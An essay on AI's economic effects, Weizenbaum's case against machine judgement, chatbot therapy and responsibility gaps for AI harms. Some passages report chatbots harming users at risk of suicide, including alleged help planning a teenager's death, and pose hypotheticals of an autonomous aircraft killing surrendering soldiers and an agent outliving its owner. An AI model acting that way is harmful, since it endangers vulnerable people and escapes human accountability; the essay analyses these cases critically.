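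Erik Brynjolfsson of Stanford reads the figures more favourably. He told Fortune (2026) that the United States was moving from an investment phase, in which firms pay to reorganise before they see results, into a "harvest phase", though he said it would take several more periods of strong growth to confirm this. His account is plausible and fits the history of electricity. But during the investment phase, a technology that will bring gains later looks much like one that won't, so weak figures cannot show whether gains will follow.

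### Building AI and using it

The enormous sums going into data centres affect the economy, as the same spending on anything else would. This spending shows only that investors expect people to use AI later, though advocates sometimes cite it as proof that AI is changing the economy.

*The AI Boom's Two Engines* (Furman, 2026) estimates the boom's effect on the American economy by running the Federal Reserve's economic model with and without it. By the third quarter of 2026, spending on data centres and their equipment was above its earlier trend by 1.3% of gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. Furman assumes that 75% of this goes on imports, which add nothing to American GDP. That leaves 0.25 × 1.3%, or about 0.3%, which is roughly the increase in GDP he finds. Including the extra spending by shareholders as share prices rise brings the total to about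 0.6%. These are total increases in GDP after two years of the boom, not additions to growth every year.

Furman stresses that the estimate comes from a single model. A different import share would change it. Axios' *Imports mute AI's boost to GDP* (2026) supports the general point, citing research that shows AI-related products rose from 15% of American imports in 2023 to 23% in 2025. Furman deliberately leaves out any gains from using AI, and he considers the signs of them "debatable and not large".

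Whether investors will get their money back is a separate matter. The economist Jared Bernstein put the industry's revenue at just under $300 billion and the amount needed to justify its investment at $2 trillion to $3 trillion, according to IBTimes UK's *Economists Warn of Permanent AI Layoffs and Weigh Donald Trump's Stimulus Options*. Some of that revenue circulates within the industry. Nvidia, for example, invested $30 billion in OpenAI, which will fill data centres with Nvidia's chips, according to The Business Times. But a crash would not show that AI is useless. American telecoms companies laid far too much optical fibre in the 1990s and several went bankrupt, yet that fibre now carries internet traffic.

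### Whether AI could remove the bottlenecks itself

The most serious objection to the normal technology thesis is that AI can help people reorganise, which past technologies such as the electric motor could not do. An agent can rewrite a firm's software, draft its new procedures and train its staff. Brynjolfsson reports that a small group of users already automate whole workflows with agents. New firms could also build themselves around AI from the start and take customers from older firms that are slow to change.

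Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many limits on AI lie outside the AI, so a system cannot overcome them by improving its own design. This is convincing for some limits, since a drug trial has to wait for patients' bodies to respond and a legislature has to vote before a law changes. It is much less convincing for ordinary office work, where the obstacle is often that nobody has had time to connect two databases or rewrite a manual. Their argument is therefore likely to hold longer in hospitals and courts than in software companies.

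Critics also object that AI has already spread faster than earlier technologies. Wells (2026), in *Will AI Investments Pay Off?*, reports that 55% of people in the United States used AI by August 2025, ahead of personal computers and the internet at the same stage. Kapoor and Narayanan answered an earlier version of this objection in 2025. They noted that a computer was expensive while a chatbot costs little or nothing to try, and that the comparison ignores how many hours people use each. oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, thinks smartphones and social media are better comparisons, and those spread in years rather than decades. oliviahelens also objects that surveys of adults miss the use of AI inside companies' software. That objection is getting stronger, because hours of human use are a poor measure once agents work unattended.

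oliviahelens also makes a more basic criticism, which grants that diffusion may be slow. Slow adoption reveals something about institutions, but it does not show that the thing they are adopting is like electricity. A technology that could eventually replace most human thinking would be unprecedented even if it took fifty years to spread. This is right, and it means the evidence on productivity and profits can support Kapoor and Narayanan's forecast of the pace without supporting their view that AI will remain a tool.

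Watters (2026), who writes about education technology, objects in *Refusing "Normal Technology"* that calling AI normal places it in a familiar story in which technology always moves forward and people must adapt. She draws on the historian David Noble, who showed how corporate and military interests shaped factory automation in post-war America. She argues that if powerful people chose that path, others can refuse it, and she wants teachers to know they have a choice.

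This is somewhat unfair to the 2025 essay, which explicitly rejects the idea that technology determines society's future. Her objection has more force against the November restatement, which she does not discuss. Kapoor and colleagues describe regulation and professional norms as bottlenecks, a word that suggests something good is waiting to get through. They do accept that slowing down can allow time to shape a technology. But a school may keep chatbots out of its classrooms because it understands them well and wants children to write their own essays, not because it is slow to adapt.

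## Judgement and calculation: Weizenbaum's argument

A school that keeps out a chatbot it knows works well needs a reason that does not depend on the chatbot's mistakes. Joseph Weizenbaum gave the best-known reason of this kind in *Computer Power and Human Reason: From Judgment to Calculation* (1976). Calculation means applying a procedure to information to reach an answer, with the goal already set. Judgement means deciding what matters in a case, including which goals and reasons should count. Weizenbaum thought that some decisions require judgement and that machines only calculate, so people should not give machines those decisions, however good the answers are.

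### ELIZA and the people who talked to it

Weizenbaum came to this view after writing ELIZA, a program that imitated a psychotherapist. ELIZA searched each typed sentence for keywords and chose a rule based on the highest-ranked one. *The Limits of Computation* explains that "everybody" outranked "I". Weizenbaum reckoned that people who say "everybody" usually have someone particular in mind, so the program asked who. Smithsonian magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* quotes another rule, which turned "I am blah" into "How long have you been blah", whatever "blah" meant.

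In a sample exchange reproduced by EMHIC Global, a user types that her boyfriend made her come here. ELIZA replies, "Your boyfriend made you come here." When she types that he says she is depressed much of the time, ELIZA replies that it is sorry to hear she is depressed. She agrees that she is unhappy, and it asks whether she thinks coming here will help her not to be unhappy. Nearly all the content comes from her. Weizenbaum chose a therapy setting because a therapist in the style of the psychologist Carl Rogers encourages the client to do most of the talking and can plausibly seem to know almost nothing about the world.

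Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with ELIZA. His secretary, who had watched him work on the program for months, asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it privately. People now use "ELIZA effect" for the tendency to credit a program with more understanding than it has. The effect has outlasted ELIZA, and The New Republic's *The Inventor of the Chatbot Tried to Warn Us About A.I.* reports that when OpenAI added voice to ChatGPT in 2023, the company's head of safety posted about a "quite emotional, personal conversation" with it.

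Weizenbaum was more disturbed that psychiatrists wanted to use such programs on patients. The Computer History Museum's *The Promise of the Doctor Program* explains that one of them, Kenneth Colby of Stanford, hoped automation might improve treatment at a time when patients in state psychiatric hospitals saw little of a therapist. But Weizenbaum had assumed that nobody could help with another person's emotional problems without sharing in that person's experience of them. In the passage of his book reprinted in *More from point of inflection* (2021), he wrote that the helper comes to understand the problems largely through empathy. He concluded that psychiatrists who thought a few keyword rules could do this work must already have had a very mechanical idea of it.

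The secretary's story is weaker evidence of delusion than people usually suppose. She knew that ELIZA was a program, and a person can want privacy to write in a diary without believing that the diary understands. In his 1976 *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*, the geneticist Joshua Lederberg wondered whether users were really confused, or found the exercise useful while knowing that they were at best talking to themselves.

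### The argument in numbered steps

Weizenbaum did not set out his argument formally, but it goes roughly like this:

1. Nobody can set a limit in principle on how intelligent a computer could become.
2. A computer's experience of the world necessarily differs from a person's, so its intelligence will always be alien to some human concerns.
3. Some decisions, such as how to treat a psychiatric patient or sentence an offender, call for judgement that people form by living a human life.
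4. A machine can make such a decision only by calculating, so even its correct answers will rest on grounds that no person should accept.
5. People should not give a decision to something that can reach it only on unacceptable grounds.
6. So people should not give machines these decisions, even when the machines' answers are correct.

The first step is a concession that supports none of the later steps, but it shows that the argument does not rely on machines being stupid. The second and third steps are mostly factual claims about machines and about what good decisions require. The main moral claims are in the last part of step 4 and in step 5, and Weizenbaum asserts them more than he defends them.

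He also stated a strong and a weak version of the conclusion on a single page, which *Judging Computation* (Berry, 2024) quotes. The strong version holds that a machine's grounds will be unacceptable "always and necessarily". The weak version holds that since nobody can "now" make computers wise, nobody ought now to give them tasks that demand wisdom. Only the weak version would stop applying if somebody built a wise machine. Many people who cite Weizenbaum seem to want the permanence of the strong version while relying on the weak one, which is much more plausible.

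Weizenbaum's account of calculation also needs revising. He described it as a logical process that could have only one outcome, but current chatbots often choose their words partly at random, so they can answer the same question differently twice. Weizenbaum would not have accepted this as evidence of judgement, since he wrote that computers "can flip coins in much more sophisticated ways" than people can. Calculation can therefore have more than one possible outcome and still not be judgement. A better way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the decider can reconsider the purpose of the decision.

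In the book, Weizenbaum also considered what machines do to the people who depend on them. He held that treating a person as less than a whole person dehumanises them. Buchanan (1976) built his summary of the book on this idea in *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason*. In his summary, it is wrong to cause people to be treated as less than whole, and computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience does not fit into language. Buchanan's summary therefore holds that it is wrong to have computers do work that needs understanding and empathy.

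Buchanan, a computer scientist at Stanford, accepted that the book raised important questions but thought its moral rule was hard to apply, because people sometimes want to be treated as anonymous, as when they vote. He also objected to Weizenbaum's suggestion that some lines of research are so plainly wrong that a scientist need not explain why. This was a good objection, because anyone who wants to keep decisions with people on the grounds that people can give reasons should give reasons too.

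### What Weizenbaum did not claim

In April 1976, Weizenbaum wrote that he was arguing against the belief that any one way of seeing the world is enough, whether it comes from science, religion or the computer. He was replying to "An Unreasonable Book", a review by John McCarthy, who ran Stanford's AI laboratory. McCarthy started a common misreading by listing, as a main point of Weizenbaum's book, that computers cannot be made to reason as powerfully as humans. Weizenbaum denied this and pointed to a passage in the book warning against saying that computers can't do something merely because nobody yet knows how to make them do it.

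Weizenbaum was partly to blame for the misreading. Lederberg also took him to predict that machines would never come close to human creative imagination, and McCarthy complained that he followed many assertions with their opposites. The historian Sarasin (2022), rereading the book more than forty years after its German edition appeared, found it sweeping and contradictory. But Weizenbaum's reply to McCarthy makes his intended position clear, and the mathematical results of 2026 are no evidence against it, because step 1 allows for them.

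### If machine therapy cured people

McCarthy and Weizenbaum agreed that people sometimes need psychotherapy. McCarthy's strongest point was to ask what the objection would be if a machine could provide it and patients got better.

Weizenbaum replied that cutting connections in the front of the brain also "cures" some mental disorders, and asked what was lost in the process. He compared the machine to a surgeon, who has to keep some psychological distance to cut into living flesh but should still inwardly see the patient as a whole person. Above all, nobody should lead patients to regard themselves as mere objects. Weizenbaum feared that therapy by computer necessarily does this, and that it would spread an image of human beings that would do the culture too much harm.

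In *Reply to Weizenbaum's Reply and Challenge to a Debate*, McCarthy (1976) refused to call the brain operation a cure because it destroys essential parts of the personality. By the same reasoning, he could reject machine therapy if it made patients think of themselves as objects, since he could count that as a harmful side effect. He did not endorse any existing program, and he thought work on a computer therapist was premature until scientists understood mental processes better. He asked only whether trying could be immoral, given medicine's usual tests for efficacy and side effects.

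McCarthy had the better argument about the individual patient. Weizenbaum wrote that the harm was unavoidable, but he gave no argument that would rule out a patient who recovers, feels perfectly human and is glad of the help. His claim is better understood as a prediction, which researchers can test. His worry about the wider culture is harder to dismiss, because a trial that follows patients for a few months could not detect a slow change in how everybody thinks about people.

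McCarthy also attacked step 2. He pointed out that people who are deaf, mute and blind experience the world very differently from others, yet develop surprisingly similar views of it. The example shows that unusual senses don't prevent understanding, but not that a computer could develop similar views, since those people still have human bodies and grow up in human families.

Two sympathetic critics tried to defend the conclusion on other grounds. Benjamin Kuipers of MIT's AI laboratory, in *Some thoughts on Joe Weizenbaum's book* (1976), expected an "enormous cultural gulf" between people and any intelligent computer. He argued that judges and psychiatrists need to share much of their culture with the people they deal with, so a computer would be unsuitable for either job. Kuipers stressed that this was a technical judgement, not a moral one, which makes it easier to defend but means that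 a machine could in principle overcome the objection. He added a separate rule that a human must be responsible for any act of a machine until somebody knows what it would mean for the machine to take responsibility.

Lederberg thought that most of the book's case against AI was repeated assertion, but he found one idea persuasive. He wrote that compassion and judgement need the lifelong experience of having been human, or "of having shared love". He also wanted anyone who claimed moral leadership to justify it on the same grounds. This addition is important because many human officials would fail that test, such as a cold or contemptuous judge who has lived a human life without acquiring the judgement that is supposed to come from it.

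### A sentencing table and a waiting list for livers

When American federal judges sentence someone, they start by consulting a table. It has 43 rows for the seriousness level of the offense and six columns for categories of criminal record. For a first offender at level 20, the range is 33 to 41 months. Until 2005 judges generally had to stay within the range. Since a Supreme Court ruling that year, they must consider it but can depart from it.

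A judge who looked up the sentencing range and always picked the middle would be calculating, and a very simple program could replace her without loss. Having a human judge therefore does not guarantee that anyone exercises judgement. The people who wrote the sentencing table exercised it when they decided how much worse a robbery is if the robber carries a gun, and a judge exercises it when she notices that the table is a poor guide to a particular robbery. A single sentencing decision can therefore involve both judgement and calculation. Weizenbaum could accept this and let computers do only the looking up, but his list of forbidden tasks would then have to name parts of jobs instead of psychiatry and judging as a whole.

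Liver transplants are a harder case for Weizenbaum's argument. Since 2002, American hospitals have ranked most adults on the waiting list by a score computed from blood tests, which estimates how likely a patient is to die within three months. The sickest generally come first. The older system gave more weight to waiting time and to whether a doctor had put the patient in intensive care, so doctors could influence the ranking. Calculation replaced some of that discretion, and many patients would reasonably prefer it because a formula applies the same rule to everyone. It is therefore sometimes reasonable to accept calculated grounds for a decision, and step 4 is false if it means that nobody ever should.

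Still, someone had to decide that the liver should go to the patient in most danger rather than the one who would gain the most years of life. Review boards consider patients whose danger the score understates. The original formula also disadvantaged women, because one of its blood tests tends to make women's kidneys look healthier than they are. People had to notice this pattern, call it unfair and change the formula, and a revised version introduced in 2023 adjusts for it. This supports a more modest version of Weizenbaum's view, in which machines may apply a rule to a life-or-death case as long as people keep choosing the rule and looking for cases it gets wrong.

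### Therapy by chatbot since 2025

In 1976 Lederberg also asked whether anyone could show by experiment that machine therapy works. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) did so for one program in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*. They randomly assigned 210 adults with depression, anxiety or a high risk of eating disorders to a chatbot called Therabot or to a waiting list. After four weeks, scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points among users and 2.6 points among those waiting. Users rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients typically rate theirs with a human therapist.

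This is good evidence that the program helped, and the participants knew that it was a program, so the benefit did not depend on deceiving them. But a waiting list is a weak comparison, so the trial does not show that Therabot is as good as a therapist, or better than a good self-help book. Therabot's developers ran the trial, and staff monitored the conversations and sometimes had to step in.

Most people who confide in a chatbot use a general product without any such monitoring. In *Expressing stigma and inappropriate responses prevents LLMs from safely replacing mental health providers*, Moore, Grabb and colleagues (2025) sent chatbots messages from imaginary patients. When a message combined the loss of a job with a factual question that hinted at suicide, some chatbots simply answered the question. The models they tested are now old, but the failure is a clear example of calculating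 when the case calls for judgement, because the chatbots gave a correct answer to a question that a person would have seen they should not answer.

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California who had killed himself that April, sued OpenAI. They alleged that ChatGPT had discouraged him from confiding in his family and had helped him plan his death. OpenAI denied responsibility and stated in a court filing that ChatGPT had urged him to seek help more than 100 times. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI agreed to settle several lawsuits by families who blamed Character.AI's chatbots for harm to their children, including deaths. Neither the allegations nor the settlements establish whether chatbots caused any of the deaths.

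OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. With 800 million weekly users, that is about 1.2 million people a week. The figure does not measure how many of them the chatbot helped and how many it harmed, and nobody outside the company can find out.

McCarthy's standard fits this evidence fairly well. It supports using a program that has passed a trial under supervision, but not a general chatbot that nobody has tested as a therapist. Weizenbaum's prediction remains untested, because a depression questionnaire does not measure whether patients come to see themselves as objects. Researchers could easily add questions about this to the next trial.

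Illinois adopted a position close to Weizenbaum's in August 2025, when it prohibited AI from providing therapy but let licensed therapists use it for administrative work. The law should keep some people away from dangerous products. It may also prevent people who cannot afford a therapist, or who face a wait of many months, from using a program like Therabot. Colby's patients were in much the same position. To defend a complete ban, Weizenbaum would have to hold that people in that position are better off with no treatment than with treatment by a machine, and his argument does little to support that claim.

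### Machines that have read the human record

Weizenbaum could assume that a computer would know little of human life except what programmers told it. Language models learn from text that includes novels, court judgments and letters to advice columns. They can discuss at length whether mercy should outweigh consistency in a particular case, and often raise a consideration that the person asking had missed.

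This greatly weakens the second step. The cultural gulf has turned out to be narrower than Kuipers had reason to expect, at least in conversation. Reading about grief is not grieving, as a defender can reply, but human professionals also learn much of what they know by reading and listening. A judge who has never been poor or addicted sentences people who are both, and nobody thinks this disqualifies her. Anyone who thinks shared experience is necessary needs to explain how much is enough, and why a person can make up for missing experience by reading while a machine can't.

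The third step holds in part. Some decisions require judgement, as the sentencing table shows, but it is now much less certain that only a human life can form it. Fluent talk about values doesn't prove that a machine has judgement, since a system could recite excellent reasons that played no part in its answer. The evidence would have to come from how it handles unfamiliar cases, and the suicide messages show how badly a fluent system can handle them. This is a reason to test machines, and one might eventually pass.

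Before he wrote the book, Weizenbaum (1967) made a useful qualification in *Contextual Understanding by Computers*. He argued that absolute understanding is impossible for people and machines alike, and that the understanding a conversation needs depends on its purpose. By that standard, a chatbot may understand enough to take someone through a breathing exercise but far too little to be alone with someone in crisis. This distinction is more helpful than a ban on machine therapy as such, although one kind of conversation can turn into the other within a few sentences.

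Late in life, Weizenbaum told Pörksen, in *The Image of Man in Artificial Intelligence*, that nobody should measure human dignity by what a machine can or cannot do, because the machine then becomes the measure of the human being. He was right, but this raises a deeper difficulty for the second and third steps of his own argument, which reserve certain decisions for people because machines lack something. On that reasoning, each improvement in machines threatens to take something away from people.

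The moral claim in the last steps does not depend on that lack, provided that someone can explain what is unacceptable about a correct decision by a machine. The fact that the decision was calculated is not enough, as the waiting list for livers shows. Weizenbaum came closer to an explanation in a 1972 article quoted in *The Limits of Computation*, where he worried that no human would be responsible for "what the machine says" anymore, and that people would then have no basis for challenging it. A prisoner could make that complaint about a sentence chosen by a machine, even if the machine had been trained on everything written about mercy and the sentence was exactly the right length.

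## Responsibility, and whether machines leave a gap in it

Weizenbaum worried that nobody would be responsible for a machine's output, but "responsible" could mean several things here. Suppose a firm that cooks school lunches lets an AI agent order its ingredients. The purchasing manager tells the agent to cut costs, and it switches to a cheaper sauce that contains peanuts. The cooks, still relying on an allergen list written for the old sauce, serve the new one to a child with a peanut allergy, who ends up in hospital.

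### Five senses of "responsible"

The agent's order caused the harm, in that the child would have been fine without it. The lorry driver who delivered the sauce also helped to cause the harm, but nobody would blame him. A duty exists before anything goes wrong. The firm had a duty to serve safe food, and part of the manager's job was to see that it did.

Answerability does not depend on fault, so the parents can demand an explanation even if everyone at the firm behaved well. Culpability means deserving blame, which usually requires knowledge and control. The manager is culpable if she knew that the agent ignored allergens and kept using it, but perhaps not if she had tested it carefully. Liability is a legal duty to pay for harm or otherwise remedy it, and a court may impose it on the firm without finding that anyone did wrong.

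A responsibility gap arises when someone ought to be responsible for a harm but nobody can fairly be held responsible, because nobody could foresee or control a machine's behaviour. This differs from a case in which somebody is to blame but investigators can't work out who. Better records can help in that case, but they can't close a responsibility gap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* notes that responsibility becomes harder to assign as systems become more complex.

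### Matthias's argument

Andreas Matthias introduced the term in 2004, in a paper called *The responsibility gap*. He began with ordinary machines. The maker's instructions tell the user what the machine will do. While it behaves that way, the user controls it and is responsible for the results, and if it behaves differently, the maker is responsible. A man who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is at fault. Nobody can write such instructions for behaviour that a machine has yet to learn. The argument runs roughly as follows:

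1. It is fair to hold people responsible for a harm only if they could foresee it and had enough control to prevent it.
2. The makers of a learning machine cannot foresee or control what it will do in a particular situation, because it keeps changing after it leaves them.
3. Its users often can't either, because it works too fast or has information that they lack.
4. The machine itself cannot be responsible.
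5. So there are harms for which nobody can fairly be responsible.

Matthias takes the claim about the machine more or less for granted. One of his examples is a lift system that learns the traffic patterns of an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. Such a system improves by trial and error, so its mistakes are part of how it works and not flaws that a programmer left in. Matthias thinks it is unrealistic to give up such machines, so he concludes that we need a moral and legal way to deal with the gap.

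Most language models differ from Matthias's lift because developers stop changing the models' numbers before release. The models' behaviour is still hard to predict, since nobody can read billions of numbers as a list of instructions. Matthias's claim about foresight therefore applies to the agent that bought the sauce, though for a somewhat different reason.

Matthias's conclusion is too broad because he mostly treats moral responsibility and legal liability together. At most, his argument shows that nobody deserves blame. The firm can still explain itself and pay. Matthias also describes a remotely controlled Mars vehicle that falls into a hole because of a sandstorm and a 20-minute signal delay. He accepts that nobody is responsible and that society bears the cost. Harms for which nobody is responsible are therefore not new, so his worry has to be that learning machines will make them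 much more common.

### Sparrow on autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow imagines an AI-controlled aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned and has reasons for what it does, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow argues that the programmers are not responsible, because they built the machine to make its own choices, and that the officer who sent it out is not responsible either. He also finds it hard to see how anyone could hold the machine responsible. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection.

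Sparrow adds the moral premise that a war is just only if someone can be responsible for the deaths in it. He argues that killing people without meeting this condition treats them like vermin, and that their families are entitled to know who was responsible and why. He concludes that using such weapons is wrong because they typically leave nobody responsible, though he allows for accidents in which nobody is at fault.

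The argument requires a machine that is autonomous enough to relieve everyone else of responsibility but not autonomous enough to bear it. Sparrow expects even very advanced machines to fall into this grey area. He reasons that when an agent acts on its own ends, nobody else can be responsible for what it does. This is somewhat plausible for a human soldier, who can take the blame himself, but much less so for a machine that merely operates unsupervised. An officer who releases a vicious dog into a crowd is still to blame for the injuries, even though the dog chose whom to bite.

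### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, argue that Matthias described only one of at least four problems.

| Gap | What is missing | In the school lunch case |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Anyone who deserves blame | The developer, the software vendor and the manager all had good reason to think the agent safe |
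| Moral accountability | People's ability to explain their decisions to one another | The manager cannot tell the cooks why the agent changed the sauce |
| Public accountability | Officials' ability to explain their actions to the public | The council chose the firm with scoring software that its staff do not understand |
| Active responsibility | The awareness, ability and will to prevent harm | The vendor's engineers think only about prices and assume that allergens are someone else's job |

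The gaps have different causes, so one remedy won't close them all. Software that explains its choices might help the manager answer the cooks, but it won't make the engineers care about allergens. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing for meaningful human control, which covers the people and institutions around a machine as well as the machine. They also point out that large organisations produced such gaps long before machine learning, whenever many people each contributed a little to a bad result.

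The list is helpful, but the word "gap" makes some of these problems sound more mysterious than they are. The vendor's engineers could and should think about allergens. Only the gap in culpability fits Matthias's description of a harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible.

### Replies to the argument for a gap

Perhaps the best reply is that nobody could predict this particular purchase, but blame doesn't require such detailed foresight. A drunk driver is to blame for hitting someone even though she could not predict whom she would hit. Suppose the vendor's tests show that the agent overlooks an allergen in one order out of 500, and the firm places ten orders every school day. The manager should then expect a dangerous order about once every 50 school days, and she is to blame if she lets the agent order without any check. Matthias dismisses such statistics because they are no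 guarantee against errors, but people rightly blame one another for taking unreasonable risks. Matthias concedes in a footnote that a manufacturer might be responsible for selling learning lifts without proper warning of the dangers. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci similarly think that a car company's manager is culpable for putting a vehicle on the road when she knew that nobody could predict its behaviour well enough.

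This reply doesn't cover cases where everyone was careful. If the firm adds a sensible check and a rare error still gets through, perhaps nobody is culpable. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, whose view Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, compare such cases to a bridge that collapses despite every reasonable precaution. They think society can accept such cases if the risk is as low as technically feasible and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that nobody has yet settled what counts as reasonable care with AI, and that engineers should not settle it alone. They note that courts have become less willing to let doctors alone define medical negligence. The objection is fair, but courts and legislators could close this gap by settling the standard of care.

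Another reply is that liability matters more than blame. Under strict liability, a person or firm must pay for certain harms however careful it was. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, considers an agent that commits a crime while pursuing a lawful goal set by its user. He would extend strict liability to such users where the risk was common knowledge, and to people whom agents hire online for physical jobs, who may not know they are taking part in a crime. In the school lunch case, strict liability would let the parents recover the hospital costs without proving who had been careless. But a rich firm may treat such payments as a running cost, and liability usually does nothing about risky behaviour until it has provably harmed someone. The parents might also receive the money without learning why the harm happened.

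Some philosophers reject the assumption that only individual people can be culpable. An organisation can know things that no single member knows. At the lunch firm, the buyers may know that the agent often changes suppliers, while the cooks know that their allergen list is old. Nobody there could have foreseen the accident alone, but the firm could have foreseen it by getting the buyers and cooks to talk to each other. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow similarly, arguing that the military chain of command already provides a way to share out responsibility. This reply leaves open how much blame each member of the organisation deserves. It is also less helpful when a developer's model, a vendor's software and a firm's habits together cause the harm, because no single organisation then has all the information. Organisations can also try to blame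 their computers.

Tigard (2021), in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, denies that technology creates a responsibility gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible process that can extend to new kinds of entity. According to Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, Peter Königs questions whether such gaps are a genuine problem. Tigard's view has some historical support, since people worked out how to hold companies responsible even though companies, like machines, have no minds of their own. But practices can take decades to adapt, and in the meantime the parents need to know whom to approach. If responsibility can extend to the machine itself, Tigard also needs to explain what blaming it would achieve.

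Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, accepts that gaps exist but thinks some are welcome. Some choices are tragic, as when two patients need the last ventilator and whoever decides will fail one of them. People who make such choices may carry the guilt for years, or may pretend to themselves that the choice was easy. A machine could make the decision without suffering from it, which is a benefit, at least if people have agreed on the rule beforehand. This does not excuse the lunch firm, because choosing a sauce is not a tragic choice. Somebody must also be responsible for deciding which choices count as tragic, since an institution that wants to avoid blame has a motive to call too many of its choices tragic.

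### Two factories and a river

A responsibility gap can arise with no machine involved. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) gives the example of two factories that can dump a pollutant into a river, where it takes 15 kg to kill the fish. The paper defines a factory as responsible if the fish die and that factory could have guaranteed their survival, whatever the other factory did. Suppose both factories dump all the pollutant they have, each without knowing what the other will do.

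| Factory A dumps | Factory B dumps | Who could have guaranteed the fish's survival? | Who is responsible? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 kg | 10 kg | A, because B's 10 kg would not have killed them | A |
| 10 kg | 10 kg | Either factory | Both |
| 20 kg | 20 kg | Neither factory | Nobody |

When both factories dump 20 kg, each can truthfully say that the fish would have died anyway. Two human buyers at the lunch firm would be in the same position if each ordered a different ingredient containing peanuts for the same meal.

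Acting in turn narrows the gap. If B decides second and knows that A has dumped nothing, B can save the fish, so B is responsible if it dumps. But if A dumps its 20 kg first, neither factory is responsible under the definition. A could not rule out that B would kill the fish, and by B's turn it is too late to save them. Jiang and Naumov then ask who is responsible for the gap itself. The answer is A, because if A had held back, any death would have been B's responsibility. They call this second-order responsibility. With three factories a third order may be necessary. They prove that if n parties each act once, in a fixed order and knowing the earlier moves, somebody is always responsible at some order no higher than n. (The harm must have been avoidable to begin with.)

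Jiang and Naumov (2025) give a real example in a companion paper, *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can get clemency only if both a board and the governor support it. If both refuse and a DNA test later proves the prisoner innocent, neither could have saved him alone, regardless of who decided first.

The definition is too narrow to fully account for blame. Most people would blame both factories for dumping a lethal quantity of poison, just as they would blame two people who independently poison the same drink. So the example shows that a plausible test for blame can fail to find a culprit, not that there is none. Second-order responsibility is still a useful idea for firms. A director who lets an agent place orders without naming anyone to check them is responsible for leaving nobody to answer for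 the result. But the theorem guarantees only that some party is responsible, and if machines count as parties, that party may not be a person.

### A claimed impossibility theorem

Tibebu and Shemtaga claim to prove that no acceptable way of sharing out responsibility exists once machines become autonomous enough. They set four requirements:

- Only those who affected the outcome bear any responsibility for it.
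- Nobody's share is greater than the probability of the outcome, given that party's own action and information.
- At least one party's share is large enough to matter.
- The shares add up to 100%.

The theorem concerns groups in which people and AI agents influence one another in a loop. An agent's autonomy score is the share of its actions that fall outside what its supervisor would approve, multiplied by the degree to which its beliefs are independent of the supervisor's. Let Λ be the lowest score among the agents in the loop. The central lemma is that nobody in the loop can foresee certain outcomes with a probability above 1 − Λ. In a loop of k members, their shares of responsibility can therefore total at most k(1 − Λ), which is less than 100% whenever Λ is greater than 1 − 1/k. With three members and a Λ of 0.7, each can bear at most 30% of the responsibility, or 90% in total, so nobody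 can bear the remaining 10% or more.

The proof rests on three assumptions. The first is that an agent's behaviour is a mixture of doing what people want and following a policy of its own. This is a reasonable rough description of some agents but, as Tibebu and Shemtaga admit, it is less natural for systems where people's wishes are only implicit in the training data. They offer a weaker condition for such systems. The second is that the feedback in the loop settles into a single stable state, which excludes runaway effects such as a crash caused by trading programs reacting to one another. The third is that a party can foresee an outcome to some extent if and only if it affects that outcome. This excludes the people Matthias was worried about, who cause a harm they could not foresee at all.

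A more serious problem is that the lemma is false. Suppose the only possible outcomes are that the loop causes harm or that it doesn't. With a Λ of 0.7, the lemma implies that nobody in the loop can give either outcome a probability above 30%. But the two probabilities must add up to 100%. The mistake is to infer that someone who doesn't know an agent's reasoning must give the outcome a low probability. A person who knows nothing about meteorology can still be 95% sure that it won't rain in the Sahara tomorrow. A related bound in the paper's appendix includes how likely the outcome was anyway, but the lemma omits this.

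The requirement that ties responsibility to probability is also hard to accept. Under it, a driver who runs a red light with a 1% chance of hitting someone, and does hit someone, bears at most 1% of the responsibility. If three people contribute to an accident that each thought 1% likely, their shares total at most 3%. The requirements therefore conflict for almost any unlikely accident, whether or not AI is involved, which is a reason to change them.

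Even on the paper's own terms, the theorem has little practical reach so far. It does not apply to any of the three main worked examples, which concern a hospital, a trading firm and a government office. Tibebu and Shemtaga simulated 3,000 invented groups, but they acknowledge that the simulations check only the model's internal consistency, and that the impossibility result no longer holds if a group as a whole can satisfy the requirement about causing the outcome. Feedback between people and agents may well make responsibility harder to trace, but this theorem does not show that it makes accountability impossible.

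### Making the machine the responsible party

If nobody else can be responsible, perhaps the law could make the machine responsible. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, treat personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society grants when it is useful, whether or not the recipient is conscious. A society can also grant only part of the bundle. Companies, for example, can own property and be sued but cannot vote. Leibo and colleagues' main precedent is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and, if the owner does not appear, sell it to pay for the harm it did. They are especially concerned about an agent that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies, because anyone it then harmed would have nobody to sue.

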